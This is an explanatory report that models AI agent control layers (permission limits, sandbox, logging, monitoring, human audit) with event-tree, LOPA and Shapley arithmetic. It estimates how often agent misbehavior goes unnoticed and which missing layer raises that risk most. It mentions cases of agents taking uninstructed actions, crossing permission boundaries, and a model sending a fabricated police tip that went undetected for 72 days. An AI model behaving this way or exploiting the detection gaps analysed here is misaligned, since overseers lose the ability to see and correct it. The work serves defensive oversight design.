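# How the absence of each AI control layer changes the probability that agent misbehavior goes undetected

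## The five control layers and the chance that misbehavior goes unnoticed

An AI agent is a software system that works toward a goal by taking actions, with little or no human direction between steps. It opens a file, runs a program or sends a message, receives the result and selects its next action. A generative model, usually a large language model, selects the actions, and ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding or a harness, connects it to its tools. An agent with access to a payment system can draft and send a payment order, while a chatbot can only draft one for a person to send.

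For this reason, organizations that run agents put safeguards, or control layers, around them. Five control layers are common: limits on the agent's permissions, a sandbox that confines it, a log of its actions, monitoring of that log, and audits by people. Governments now urge similar measures on ordinary adopters as well as AI laboratories. Edwards (2026) reported in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom listed privilege and accountability among the main risks of agents, and asked for gradual deployment, rigorous monitoring and human oversight.

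An operator (the organization that runs the agent) may have all five layers or only some of them. How much more misbehavior goes undetected without a given layer depends on what the others catch, so this section starts with the share of misbehavior that gets past all five.

### What counts as misbehavior

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a workable definition of misbehavior in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to those who deploy them. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. They call misbehavior an SI control incident, in which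 one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator imposed these policies and measures to set the scope of the task or to keep people in charge of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action.

The definition is broad in some respects, since an incident need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the organization. The examples NIST, NSA and CISA give are unauthorized financial transactions, unauthorized messages to outsiders and unauthorized control of physical machinery.

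The definition is narrow in one direction. If an agent obeys text that an attacker planted for it to read (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. The same goes for a model with a deliberately built backdoor. In TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga called this exclusion a blind spot. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, a news article that relays an analysis sponsored by the identity-security firm BeyondTrust, raises a related objection that investigators will struggle to apply the distinction because the agent's intent is often unknown at the moment of an incident. Both objections are reasonable for someone handling a live incident, but they matter less for a model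 of agents that go wrong without outside direction, and the agencies' distinction suits that purpose.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Near-misses and control incidents correspond only roughly to blocked attempts and completed acts. An agent that defeats its permission limits but is then stopped by its sandbox has already compromised a control, so the agencies could count an incident even though the agent never achieved its goal. The model below uses simpler categories, in which an attempt is any uninstructed action of the kind the agencies describe, and each attempt either succeeds or fails.

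### What each layer does

Suppose a government office runs an agent to sort invoices and prepare payments, which an official then approves. Each control layer has a function in this example.

Permission limits determine what the agent's account can do. NIST, NSA and CISA put this under the security principle of least privilege, which means giving the agent only the information, systems and tools that its task requires. The invoice agent can read invoices and write draft payments. Its account cannot release money, so if the agent tries, the payment system rejects the attempt.

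A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent's programs can reach, whatever rights its account holds. The agencies' recommendations include infrastructure that the operator discards after a single use, and a strict list of permitted network addresses with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Suppose the invoice agent finds an official's password in an email attachment and could get around its permission limits by logging in to the bank as that official. The connection would still fail because the bank's address is not on the list.

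Logging records the agent's commands, messages and calls to other programs, and when each happened. According to Lebanon24, the agencies ask for logs that resist tampering and carry trustworthy timestamps, so that investigators can reconstruct the agent's path. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder advises operators to rely on records that the receiving system creates, such as the bank's own, because the agent does not write those. Logging does not itself detect misbehavior, and the log will lack an act if nobody set up recording for the channel the agent used, or if someone or something deleted the entry.

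Monitoring is the routine, mostly automatic reading of the log as it fills, with an alert to a person when something looks wrong. The monitor may be a list of rules or a second AI model. TechRadar lists the four places the agencies name for monitoring: the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. The Mitiga co-founder objects that this list omits identity, meaning the access tokens and service accounts through which a deployed agent acts. He has a commercial interest, but his point is fair. On the network, the invoice agent with the borrowed password may look like any official logging in.

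In the model, human audit means that a person later reads a sample of the records of what the agent did, whether or not there was an alert. In this field, "audit" can also mean a review of the safeguards themselves. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* uses it this way when it summarizes a recommendation that organizations bring in outside auditors to assess their control, monitoring and detection arrangements.

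The five layers fall into three groups, based on when they act and what they achieve. Permission limits and the sandbox are prevention layers, which stop an act before the agent completes it. Monitoring and human audit are detection layers, which bring a completed act to a person's attention. Logging is the only recording layer, and it is useful only for the information it gives monitors and auditors. In the model, an alert sent to a mailbox nobody opens counts as a miss by the monitor, because no one has seen it.

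Each prevention or detection layer has a catch rate, which is the share of the misbehavior reaching that layer that it stops or reports. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate. For example, a sandbox with a catch rate of 60% stops 60% of the misbehavior that the permission limits let through, not 60% of all the misbehavior the agent attempts. Logging has no catch rate, and the corresponding number is the share of completed acts that it records.

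### Event trees and layers of protection

Engineers in nuclear power and chemicals have long worked with safeguards in series, and two of their methods carry over.

The textbook chapter *Event Tree and Fault Tree Analysis* defines an event tree as a diagram of the possible events in an accident sequence, with only two outcomes at each step, success or failure. In the chapter's example, an engine catches fire and an automatic system cuts off the fuel. If the fire goes out, the sequence ends. If it doesn't, the fire suppression system either works or fails. The analyst draws the branches, finds a failure probability for each safeguard, calculates the probability of each path and judges whether the outcome is acceptable. A University of Idaho textbook sets out these steps and traces the use of event trees in probabilistic risk assessment to nuclear power.

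The nuclear work also changed what analysts assumed. In a conventional safety analysis, engineers specified enough redundancy to keep the safety features running and then did not consider their total failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study*, published in the 1970s, treated every failure as possible and assigned each a probability. A model of agent safeguards should do the same for the five layers, because none of them works every time.

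The other method is layers of protection analysis, or LOPA, from the chemical industry. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), explains that companies wanted it because project teams argued over how many safeguards a plant needed and how strong they had to be, and the loudest or most persistent person occasionally settled the matter. LOPA replaced some of that arguing with simple arithmetic. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause arises, and multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails when called on, which is the same as the miss rate. The analyst then compares the result with the risk the company is willing to accept.

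The arithmetic is worth little unless the safeguards included in it meet LOPA's rule. CEP's *LOPA*, an article in the chemical engineers' magazine, says a layer must be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer prevents the consequence when it works as designed. An independent layer does not rely on another layer's components, and the event that started the trouble does not disable it. An auditable layer is one that someone can check. AIChE's *Independent protection layer*, a glossary entry of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, expands the list to seven attributes, including access security and management of change. An operator of AI agents would recognize both, since they concern who can alter a safeguard and who checks it after a change.

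Whether all five layers satisfy this rule depends on which consequence the analyst chooses to prevent. If the consequence is the forbidden act itself, monitoring and audit do not qualify because they come too late. They do qualify if the consequence is a forbidden act that nobody notices, because a report prevents that outcome as surely as a block does. The model uses this second consequence, called an unnoticed completed act, which is misbehavior that passes every prevention layer and that no detection layer reports.

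Logging fails the rule under any interpretation, because the CCPS glossary requires that a barrier be able to work on its own, and a log cannot. Monitoring and audit both read the log, so they share a component, and a strict analyst would not credit them as two separate layers. In *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis*, Jin states LOPA's basic assumption that a layer gets no credit if it depends on another, but observes that many real processes have layers that depend on each other to some extent.

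The event tree can account for the log that monitoring and audit share by giving logging its own branch, ahead of both detection layers. If the log has no entry for the misbehavior, monitoring and audit both fail, but if it has one, either layer can still detect it. The model still assumes that, given an entry, the monitor's failure doesn't change the probability that the auditor fails too, which is doubtful where one team or supplier is responsible for both.

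Control layers should be testable, but this requirement is easy to put off. *Auditing IPLs*, a conference paper on chemical plants, says that analysts usually settle effectiveness and independence during the LOPA but leave auditability until someone is assigned to audit the layers, which may never happen. NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to test their controls before deployment, with people and AI systems playing the attacker. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want monitors tested the same way, and that operators should confirm that monitors, logging, network lists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. An operator that has never tried to get a forbidden act past its own monitor does not know the monitor's catch rate.

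### The model, step by step

The values in the table are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not measurements from any real operator. The right-hand columns track 1,000 attempts through the layers.

| Layer | Type | Assumed value | Reach it, of 1,000 attempts | Stopped, recorded or reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Prevention | stop 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Sandbox | Prevention | stops 60% | 500 | 300 |
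| Logging | Recording | records 95% | 200 | 190 |
| Monitoring | Detection | reports 80% | 190 | 152 |
| Human audit | Detection | reports 7% | 38 | about 3 |

Permission limits stop half of the 1,000 attempts. The sandbox stops 300 (60%) of the remaining 500, so 200 go through. The probability that an attempt gets past both layers is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Logging records 190 (95%) of those 200 acts. The other ten go undetected because both detection layers read only the log. Monitoring reports 152 of the recorded acts and misses 38.

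Audit is the last layer that can catch those 38 acts. The auditor recognizes 70% of the misbehavior in the records he or she reads, but reads only one record in ten, so the catch rate is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 and the miss rate is 0.93. This assumes that the auditor picks records at random; one who knew where to look would do better. At 7%, audit finds between two and three of the 38 acts and leaves about 35.

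Ten acts without a record and 35 that both readers missed make 45 unnoticed completed acts in 1,000 attempts. In one line:

0.5 × 0.4 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.93] = 0.045

The two factors in front are the miss rates of the prevention layers. The square bracket holds the two ways in which a completed act can stay unnoticed: no record exists (0.05), or a record exists and both monitoring and audit miss it (0.95 × 0.2 × 0.93 = 0.177). An ordinary LOPA calculation would be one long multiplication, because only one path leads to the bad outcome. Here two paths lead to it, and the log is where they part. With letters in place of numbers, where *p*, *s*, *m* and *a* are the catch rates of permission limits, sandbox, monitoring and audit and *l* is the share of acts that logging records, the probability is

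(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)[(1 − *l*) + *l*(1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)]

A reader can put any other assumptions into this formula.

Ignoring the shared log understates the share of completed acts that go unnoticed, and the error grows as the detection layers improve. If an analyst treated monitoring and audit as wholly separate, each with its own 5% of missing records, the unnoticed share at these values would come out at 0.224 instead of 0.227. The difference is this small only because the assumed audit is so weak. If audit also caught 80% of what it received, the same mistake would give 0.058, while the correct figure, 0.088, is about 50% higher.

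About 35 of the 45, or 78%, are in the log, but either nobody read the evidence or nobody recognized it for what it was. For an operator with these layers, ineffective log review is a much bigger problem than missing records.

The model applies the same catch rates to every attempt, however skilled, and leaves out repeat attempts by blocked agents and the burden of false alarms. It also ignores delay, so a report counts however late it comes. The Mitiga co-founder, in TechRadar, cites Anthropic's disclosure that one of its AI models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. In the model, that act would count as noticed despite the delay.

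The assumed values deserve more suspicion than the formula. In a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology in that area as nascent. The *Reactor Safety Study* shows what can happen when poorly supported numbers are treated as authoritative. According to an NRC history, limited data made the study's calculations uncertain, but its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with great assurance, and critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the commission set up an outside review in 1977. The figure of 0.045 has much less support than the reactor figures had. It can serve as a baseline for comparing sets of layers under the same assumptions, but not as an estimate of any operator's risk.

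### Three meanings of "undetected"

"How much misbehavior goes undetected" could mean any of three quantities, which range from 0.045 to 0.845 with identical layers.

The rate just derived is 0.045 unnoticed completed acts per attempt, or about one in every 22 attempts. To estimate the number of such acts, the operator would have to multiply this rate by the number of attempts, which the model does not supply. Real counts are hard to use for this because a laboratory can disclose only the incidents it noticed. For example, Lebanon24 cites one laboratory's disclosure of six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, which suggests that such events are rare but leaves out any that went unnoticed.

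The unnoticed share of completed acts has a smaller denominator. Of the 200 acts that go through, about 45 escape notice, a share of 0.227. An investigator who knows that some acts succeeded can use this figure to estimate how many of them the staff missed. It measures logging, monitoring and audit, and does not depend on the prevention layers, because their miss rates cancel out in the division. A sandbox that stopped 90% of what reached it would cut the number of completed acts to a quarter, but the share would still be 0.227.

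The probability that an attempt goes unnoticed, counting blocked attempts, depends on what happens after a block. The payment system may refuse the invoice agent and message an official, or it may only refuse. If every block is reported to a person, only the 45 unnoticed completed acts count, and the probability is 0.045. If no block is reported, the 800 blocked attempts also go unnoticed, and it rises to 0.845. If half are reported, it is 0.445. Silent blocks lose useful information, since an agent that keeps trying to release money is worth knowing about even if it always fails. Lebanon24 reports that the agencies want operators to preserve records of an agent's denied actions, and NIST, NSA and CISA observe that near-misses may reveal weaknesses in the controls.

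The count that includes silent blocks is a poor measure of safety, though, because it can get worse when the sandbox improves. Raising the sandbox's assumed catch rate from 60% to 80% halves the number of acts that go through. Yet the figure rises from 0.845 to 0.923, because more attempts end in a silent block and fewer in an act that monitoring could report.

The number of unnoticed completed acts per attempt has neither defect, because it counts only misbehavior that took effect and rises whenever any of the five layers gets weaker, whether that layer is a sandbox or a monitor. From here on, "risk" means this quantity, which is 0.045 when all five layers are in place.

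## Which missing layer raises the risk most

An operator that lacks one of the five layers has a risk above 0.045, and how far above depends on which layer is missing. Nuclear engineers face the same problem when a pump is out for repair, or when a plant's owner wants to know which valves need the most careful testing. They use importance measures, which quantify how much a system's risk depends on one of its parts. Three of these measures suit the model of agent safeguards, and they rank the layers differently because each captures a different aspect of that dependence.

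### Three importance measures

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two of the measures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Risk achievement worth measures how much a system currently relies on a part. The analyst assumes the part has failed, recalculates the risk, and divides the result by the current risk. A value of 3 means the risk triples without the part. The name refers to the part's worth in achieving the current level of risk.

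Risk reduction worth measures how much improving a part could reduce risk. The analyst divides the present risk by what the risk would be if the part never failed. Vesely and colleagues recommended this measure for choosing improvements, and recommended risk achievement worth for deciding which features most need maintenance and reliability checks.

Birnbaum importance, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, measures how much a system's reliability changes when the reliability of one part changes a little. Security analysts use it too, for example in *RIoTS* (2019), a study of supply-chain threats to connected devices. In the agent model, the risk changes linearly with any single rate, so a layer's Birnbaum importance is the risk with that layer absent minus the risk with it perfect.

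The right measure of importance depends on who will use it. *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) separates the effect of repairing a broken part from the effect of breaking a working one. The first matters to someone who defends a system or selects parts to upgrade, while the second would interest a saboteur. If parts fail independently, the two effects add up to Birnbaum importance. An operator who wants to know how much a missing layer raises risk needs the second effect, so risk achievement worth comes first here.

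### Removing one layer at a time

*Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022), a study of drone flights, describes a calculation in which the analyst finds the present risk, removes one feature without changing the others, and divides the new risk by the old. In the agent model, removing a layer means setting its catch rate to zero or, for logging, the share of acts it records. The table uses the teaching values from the previous section, which are assumptions.

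| Missing layer | Completed acts, of 1,000 attempts | Risk | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Logging | 200 | 0.200 | 4.4 |
| Monitoring | 200 | 0.187 | 4.1 |
| Sandbox | 500 | 0.113 | 2.5 |
| Permission limits | 400 | 0.091 | 2.0 |
| Human audit | 200 | 0.048 | 1.06 |

Removing logging raises the risk most, even though logging doesn't detect misbehavior itself. Without a log, the monitor and the auditor have nothing to read, so all 200 completed acts go undetected. Without monitoring, the auditor still has 190 records to sample and finds about 13 of the acts, which leaves 187 undetected. Those 13 acts account for the difference between the top two rows. As long as both detection layers read only the log, losing logging raises the risk at least as much as losing monitoring, whatever the layers' catch rates, because it disables both the monitor and the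 auditor.

In the agent model, the probability that the monitor misses an act is 0.2 if a record exists and 1 if it does not. Someone ranking the layers by judgment could easily have overlooked this dependence and put logging last, since logging itself neither stops nor reports anything. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that this kind of error is typical of qualitative assessment, which generally ignores how the failure of one part changes the chance that another fails. Her remedy is to calculate the probability of two events together as the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first.

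Removing a prevention layer raises the risk by increasing the number of completed acts. Without the sandbox, 500 acts go through instead of 200, and staff still notice the same proportion of them, so the risk rises 2.5 times. The office suffers more harm but also sees more of it. If it lost its log instead, the harm would stay the same but staff would see none of it.

Audit ranks last mainly because the assumed audit misses 93% of what reaches it. *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) shows that a part's risk achievement worth can never exceed one divided by its probability of failure. Removing a part that usually fails adds little risk, because the present risk already reflects most of its failures. Audit's ceiling is therefore 1/0.93, or about 1.08, however the other four layers change. The ceiling is 5 for monitoring and 20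 for logging.

In nuclear practice, a part often counts as significant for safety when its risk achievement worth is above 2, a threshold that Vrbanić and colleagues describe as well established. By that rule, logging, monitoring and the sandbox would be significant, audit would not, and permission limits would be exactly at the threshold. Permission limits would qualify if they stopped 51% of attempts, but not if they stopped 49%. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that any such criterion is somewhat arbitrary and that different applications used different cutoffs. The factors in the table are therefore better used to rank the layers roughly than to decide which ones are significant.

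The step in which "all the others keep their values" also assumes that the sandbox would still stop 60% of misbehavior without the permission limits. That figure covers only misbehavior that has already passed the limits. Without them, the sandbox would also have to deal with the 500 attempts they used to stop, and it may do better or worse on those. If it stopped all 500, the permission limits would be redundant and removing them would not change the risk. If it stopped none, 700 acts would go through and the risk would rise 3.5 times. The 2.0 in the table assumes that the sandbox stops 60% of both groups. An operator can check this by testing with the permission limits switched off, rather than with every layer in place.

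### How the wiring changes the ranking

Logging ranks first because monitoring, in this design, reads the log. A monitor can also read the agent's actions live, for example from the commands that pass between the model and its tools, or from traffic at the network gateway. Such a monitor could alert someone to the invoice agent's attempt to log in at the bank even if nobody had set up recording for that channel. It would still only report the attempt; if it could stop the attempt in time, it would be a prevention layer.

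With live monitoring, an act goes unnoticed only if the monitor misses it and the audit also fails, either because no record exists or because the auditor does not find it:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.93] = 0.037

The baseline risk is therefore 0.037 instead of 0.045. The effect on the risk achievement worths is much larger.

| Missing layer | Monitoring reads the log | Monitoring reads actions live |
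|---|---|---|
| Logging | 4.4 | 1.07 |
| Monitoring | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Sandbox | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Permission limits | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Human audit | 1.06 | 1.07 |

Logging falls from first place to joint last. Only the auditor now needs the log, so losing the log has the same effect as losing the auditor. Monitoring rises to 5.0, its maximum, because an act can now go unnoticed only if the monitor misses it.

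Live monitoring doesn't increase the share of visible acts that either layer catches, and in normal operation it prevents only about eight unnoticed acts per 1,000 attempts. It helps most when the log fails, when the risk is 0.040, compared with 0.200 if the monitor reads the log. An operator that compared only the baseline risks of the two designs might decide that the modest improvement was not worth the trouble.

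It can be hard to tell which of the two designs an operator has. A supplier may describe a monitor as live even though it gets its data from the same software that writes the log, so one fault in that software disables both. The operator can check by switching logging off in a trial, having someone stage a forbidden act and seeing whether an alert arrives. Even if it does, the figure of 1.07 is not a reason to drop the log, because the model covers only whether someone notices an act. The people who then investigate the act need records to find out what happened.

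### How the assumed rates change the ranking

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that a poor or incomplete risk assessment distorts the importance measures calculated from it. It wanted the experts who categorize a plant's parts to see sensitivity analyses, which repeat a calculation with different inputs. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* includes one such method, which repeats the removal calculation for many sampled sets of input values and records how widely each risk achievement worth varies around its average. The agent model is small enough for a reader to see the pattern without sampling.

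For a prevention layer, risk achievement worth is one divided by the layer's own miss rate. The sandbox misses 40%, so its value is 1/0.4, or 2.5. Nothing else in the model affects this value, so it was the same in both columns of the last table. For logging, when monitoring reads the log, risk achievement worth is one divided by the share of completed acts that go unnoticed, which is 1/0.227, or about 4.4. Logging therefore outranks the sandbox whenever the detection layers together miss a smaller share than the sandbox does.

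This comparison depends mostly on the share of recorded acts that the monitor reports. If it reported 90% instead of the assumed 80%, missing logging would multiply the risk by 7.2 and missing monitoring would multiply it by 6.7. At 50%, those factors would be only 2.0 and 1.9, and the missing sandbox, still at 2.5, would raise the risk most. The missing sandbox ranks first when the monitor reports less than about 60% of recorded acts, second between roughly 60% and 63%, where it falls between logging and monitoring, and third above that.

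Removing the sandbox would also raise the risk more than removing logging if the sandbox stopped more than about 77% of what reached it, even with the monitor at 80%. An operator could plausibly misjudge catch rates by enough to cross either threshold, since little is known about realistic rates, as a later section shows. Logging matters most when a fairly good monitor reads the log behind a middling sandbox, but not when the monitor is poor.

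The ranking also depends on what the operator means by "undetected". If it means the share of completed acts that go unnoticed, missing logging and missing monitoring still have risk achievement worths of 4.4 and 4.1, but both prevention layers have exactly 1 because they do not affect that share. An official therefore cannot use this measure to judge whether the office can do without a sandbox.

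### A missing layer compared with a better one

Audit has a risk achievement worth of 1.06, so dropping the present audit would raise the risk only slightly. A separate measure, risk reduction worth, shows how much a better audit could lower the risk. An operator short of money who looks only at the first figure could mistake audit for an unimportant layer and cut its budget.

| Layer | Risk if absent | Risk if perfect | Risk reduction worth | Birnbaum importance |
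|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | 0.091 | 0 | unlimited | 0.091 |
| Sandbox | 0.113 | 0 | unlimited | 0.113 |
| Logging | 0.200 | 0.037 | 1.2 | 0.163 |
| Monitoring | 0.187 | 0.010 | 4.5 | 0.177 |
| Human audit | 0.048 | 0.010 | 4.5 | 0.038 |

A perfect auditor, who read every record and recognized every forbidden act, would cut the risk from 0.045 to 0.010. The remaining risk comes from the ten acts per 1,000 attempts that have no record. Perfect logging would cut the risk only to 0.037, because most unnoticed acts are already in the log. Losing the log would raise the risk far more than perfecting it would lower it. The audit as practiced barely reduces the risk, but a perfect one could reduce it as much as a perfect monitor.

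The entries for the prevention layers are less informative. A perfect sandbox would prevent any misbehavior from being completed, so the risk would be zero and the ratio would be unbounded. No operator can obtain a perfect sandbox or a perfect auditor. *RIoTS* sensibly suggests replacing the perfect value with the lowest risk that is realistic for the layer.

A more realistic ceiling for audit is for the auditor to read every record instead of one in ten, with the assumed recognition rate still at 70%. The risk would then be 0.021, less than half the baseline. For each additional tenth of the records read, the auditor would find about 2.7 more acts per 1,000 attempts. Raising the monitor's catch rate from 80% to 90% would instead bring the risk down to 0.028, and raising the recorded share from 95% to 99% would bring it to 0.039.

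Birnbaum importance measures the effect of small improvements to a layer. Raising a layer's catch rate by one percentage point reduces unnoticed acts per 1,000 attempts by about 1.8 for monitoring, 1.6 for logging, 1.1 for the sandbox, 0.9 for permission limits and 0.4 for audit. These figures don't account for cost. Improving audit by one point may take only a few more hours of reading, while the same gain in monitoring could require a new monitor, so a sensible operator would divide each figure by the cost of the improvement.

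The way an operator reduces risk also affects how much that risk rises if a layer later fails. Vrbanić and colleagues compare two ways of halving the risk of a system that relies on a single safeguard with a 10% chance of failure. Halving the safeguard's chance of failure doubles its risk achievement worth from 10 to 20. Adding a backup that works half the time reduces the risk by the same amount but leaves the original safeguard's risk achievement worth at 10.

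The agent model gives a similar result. The operator can reach a risk of 0.028 with a monitor that catches 90%, or it can keep the monitor at 80% and raise the audit's catch rate from 7% to about 54%, which at the assumed recognition rate means reading roughly three records in four. If the monitor then breaks down, the risk rises to 0.187 (6.7 times its normal level) in the office that improved its monitor, and to 0.098 (3.6 times) in the office that improved its audit. The better monitor may well be cheaper, but it leaves the office more dependent on one piece of software.

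### Layers that work only together

Each figure so far shows the effect of changing one layer, and these effects cannot simply be added or multiplied to find the effect of changing several. Suppose an operator has only permission limits and a sandbox, and its risk is 0.200. Adding only a log leaves the risk at 0.200 because nobody reads the log, and adding only a monitor also leaves it at 0.200 because the monitor has no log to read. Adding both lowers the risk to 0.048.

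Missing logging raises the risk 4.4 times and missing monitoring raises it 4.1 times, but losing both raises it only 4.4 times, because the monitor is useless without the log. Multiplying the two factors would give an 18-fold increase, to about 0.82, which is impossible because only 200 of 1,000 attempts get past the prevention layers. The effects of the two prevention layers do multiply, so losing both raises the risk 2.5 × 2.0 = 5 times, to 0.227.

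Removing layers one at a time can also understate how much they matter together. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards listed this among the limitations of importance measures, which analysts usually calculate for single parts, even though a group of parts can be significant when none of its members is. In the agent model, suppose that audit caught 80% of what reached it, as monitoring does. Losing either layer would raise the risk 2.7 times, since the other would still catch most of the recorded acts. Losing both would raise it 11.4 times. An operator that looked only at single removals would underestimate the effect of a budget cut that ended both. A later section explains why such losses tend to coincide.

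Because of these joint effects, the increases in risk from removing each layer separately do not add up to the reduction from having all three. Logging, monitoring and audit together lower the risk from 0.200 to 0.045, a reduction of 0.155. Removing only logging raises the risk by 0.155, removing only monitoring raises it by 0.141, and removing only audit raises it by 0.003. These increases sum to 0.299, almost twice the total reduction, because the reduction that logging and monitoring achieve together is counted nearly in full for each of them.

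Game theorists solved this accounting problem for groups of people. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a procedure in which players join a group in random order, with every order equally likely. Each player gets credit for what they add to the players who joined before them, and the average of that credit over all the orders is the player's Shapley value.

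One of Shapley's examples is close to the case of logging and monitoring. Each player owns either a right glove or a left glove, a pair sells for one dollar, and a single glove is worthless. With one glove of each kind, each owner's value is 50 cents. With one right glove and two left gloves, the owner of the right glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each, because the right glove is scarce and both of them need it. Logging corresponds to the right glove, and monitoring and audit correspond to the left gloves, although the assumed audit is very weak.

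Logging's value is the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the three layers can be added. It adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, 0.152 when only monitoring comes before it, 0.013 when only audit does, and the full 0.155 in the two orders where it comes last. The average is 0.079. The same calculation gives 0.072 for monitoring and 0.003 for audit. Before rounding, the three values add up to 0.155, with nothing counted twice.

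Reliability engineers had been using a version of this method without knowing it. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip pointed out that an importance measure by Barlow and Proschan assigns the same weights as Shapley's when parts fail independently and are interchangeable in how they fail. More recently, *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies Shapley values to the actions of interacting agents to divide responsibility for an extreme event. Each action's share reflects how much it raises the risk above a safe baseline in combination with other actions. An action that makes no difference in any combination gets a share of zero.

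The ranking changes again when the calculation covers all five layers and starts from an agent with no safeguards and a risk of 1. Of the total reduction of 0.955, the sandbox accounts for 0.351, permission limits 0.278, logging 0.166, monitoring 0.152 and audit 0.008. The sandbox ranks first because it reduces the risk whatever order the layers are added in, and it reduces it most when added early, while much of the risk remains. Logging reduces the risk only when monitoring or audit is also present, since both work by reading the log and have no effect without it.

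These values share credit fairly, which is useful when a manager has to justify five budgets, for example. But they are a poor guide to what an operator should do next, because they average over orders of adding layers that no sensible operator would follow, such as buying a monitor long before there is a log for it to read. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred to compare the actual options by their effect on risk wherever possible. That comparison is easy in the agent model because five layers, each present or absent, make only 32 combinations.

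An operator that always adds the layer with the largest immediate benefit can end up with more risk than necessary. It starts with the sandbox, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.4, and then adds permission limits, which halve it to 0.2. After that, adding the log, the monitor or the audit alone doesn't lower the risk, so each seems a waste of money and the operator stops. A sandbox, a log and a monitor, one more layer in total, would have lowered the risk to 0.096.

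## What is known about how much each layer catches

The baseline risk of 0.045 and the rankings based on it depend on five assumed rates. Some of these now have evidence behind them, mostly from companies that make coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. The table grades each rate by its evidence. "Measured in use" means the figure comes from agents doing real work, "measured in tests" means someone staged the misbehavior, and "guessed" means the value is a judgment.

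| Layer | Assumed rate | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | stop 50% | Guessed for fixed limits; measured in tests where a user approves each risky action |
| Sandbox | stops 60% | Guessed |
| Logging | records 95% | Guessed |
| Monitoring | reports 80% | Measured in use on 52 cases, and in larger tests |
| Human audit | reports 7% | The operator sets the share of records read; recognition measured in tests, mainly of AI auditors |

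### Permission limits

Some permission limits are fixed, such as the one that keeps the invoice agent's account from releasing money. A fixed limit that works stops everything it covers, so its catch rate is the share of misbehavior it covers. That share differs from office to office, and the assumed 50% is a guess at it.

A small trial may not much improve a guess at how much a layer catches, because agents seldom try to cross the boundaries set for them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, an enforced gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. When the agents had a neutral set of written rules but no gate, they crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

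Many coding agents also have a softer limit, asking the user before running a risky command. There is better data on this limit than on the stricter ones, but the results are worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts.

A careful reviewer could also have an approval rate that high, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an AI reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests but denied 90.3% of staged cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted.

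Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with automatic review. Still, if the invoice office used similar prompts and its officials caught 13.6% instead of 50%, its risk would be 0.078.

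### The sandbox and the log

Less evidence supports the 60% figure for the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 had to leave it. These counts indicate how often ordinary work reaches the sandbox's limits, but not what share of misbehavior a sandbox stops.

The interruptions indirectly lower the catch rate, because they give people a reason to turn the sandbox off. According to Trębacz and colleagues, frustrated users switch to a mode in which the local environment enforces no rules, or they write exceptions broad enough to let any Python command run outside the sandbox. If a sandbox stopped 80% of the misbehavior that reached it, but staff disabled it in a quarter of their sessions, its average catch rate would be 60%, assuming misbehavior was equally common with the sandbox on and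 off.

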